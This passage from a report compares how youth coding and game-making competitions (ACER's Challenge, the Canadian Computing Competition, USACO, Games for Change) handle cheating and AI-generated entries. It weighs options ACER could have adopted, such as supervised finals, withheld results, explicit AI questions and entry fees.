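| The Challenge | A game, over weeks or months | A mentor, who did not have to watch the work | Free; sponsors; volunteer judges | A hoodie |
| Canadian Computing Competition | A three-hour test | Teachers at school | C$10 fee; a sponsor; a university centre | A place at the national olympiad, help with university admission |
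| USA Computing Olympiad | Online tests and a final | Final only | Sponsors; volunteer staff | A place at the training camp or on the national team |
| Games for Change | A game, over several months | An adult's consent, but no supervised making | Sponsors; staff and expert judges | A $10,000 scholarship |

The two olympiads could respond by watching students more closely because a test lasts only a few hours and each test has new problems. A student who cheated in January has to solve different problems in March with a supervisor in the room. The same check would not work for the game challenge, because students cannot remake a ten-week game in an afternoon to prove that it was theirs.

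The Canadian test also has an online grader, so CEMC does not need hundreds of volunteer hours to mark it and can ask teachers to focus on supervision. ACER needed people to play every game and write comments before anyone could check authorship.

The olympiads also had a stronger reason to continue. Each has to choose a national team and would have lost its usual way of doing so by closing, whereas ACER had no such duty. The olympiads' survival therefore shows what organisers can do when they have to, which may be more than ACER could reasonably have asked of its volunteers.

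### What ACER could have borrowed

CEMC's decision to withhold results for a year would have been the easiest step for ACER to copy. ACER could have sent every team its comments, named no winners in 2026 and used the following months to design a better contest. This would have disappointed honest finalists, as it did in Canada, but younger students could have tried again. Withholding results would also have been simpler for ACER than for CEMC, since no university was waiting for the scores.

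ACER could also have stopped ranking its youngest entrants while keeping prizes for older ones, much as CEMC dropped its Junior honour roll and kept the Senior one. Interviews and supervised finals are hardest to arrange for eight-year-olds, who also have the least to gain from a national ranking. The Canadian example only partly supports this option, because CEMC still gives Junior students a score and awards certificates to those in the top quarter.

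Screen recordings would have worked poorly for the Australian challenge because a recording of one computer at home does not show the phone beside it or the laptop in the next room. In Canada, a teacher is there to notice those. Recordings would have made more sense for a single session at school. Storage would have been easy enough, since a team working two hours a week for ten weeks would produce a little over three gigabytes at CEMC's settings.

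The challenge could have modelled such a session on USACO's supervised final. Finalists could have made a small game on a surprise theme at their own schools, sharing one computer per team as at ProgComp. A surprise theme would have been harder to rehearse at home than a feature of the team's own game. The small game would not have proved who made the team's contest entry, and a team of artists might have struggled without its usual tools. But if a team could not get a character to move, judges would have had reason to ask how it made its entry.

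Young people already make games for competitions this way. GGJ Next, the Global Game Jam's youth programme, tells local organisers to have students submit their games to Games for Change as the last step of the jam. ACER could have added a similar option alongside the long contest, with a separate prize for games made at a supervised event. Teams could then have chosen between working at home for ten weeks and entering a jam, where the results would have been more trustworthy. But a jam would have given students less practice at planning and persistence, so it could not have replaced the whole Challenge.

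The Challenge could easily have copied Games for Change's rules. A direct question about AI on the entry form is harder to overlook than an instruction to mention it in a report, and an explicit ban on generated games would have given judges a clear basis for acting when a team admitted to submitting one. Automatic disqualification is harder to justify for children, who may not realise that a tool has added AI code to their program.

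More checking would have needed more people or money. At C$10 each, the 5,860 entrants to the 2026 Canadian test would have brought in C$58,600 before any processing charges. A similar fee from the Challenge's roughly 1,000 entrants in 2025 would have raised about $10,000, perhaps enough to pay someone to arrange interviews with finalists. But ACER had started the Challenge partly for disadvantaged students, and a fee would have discouraged some of them. ACER could have waived the fee for schools that asked, or looked for a sponsor to cover it.
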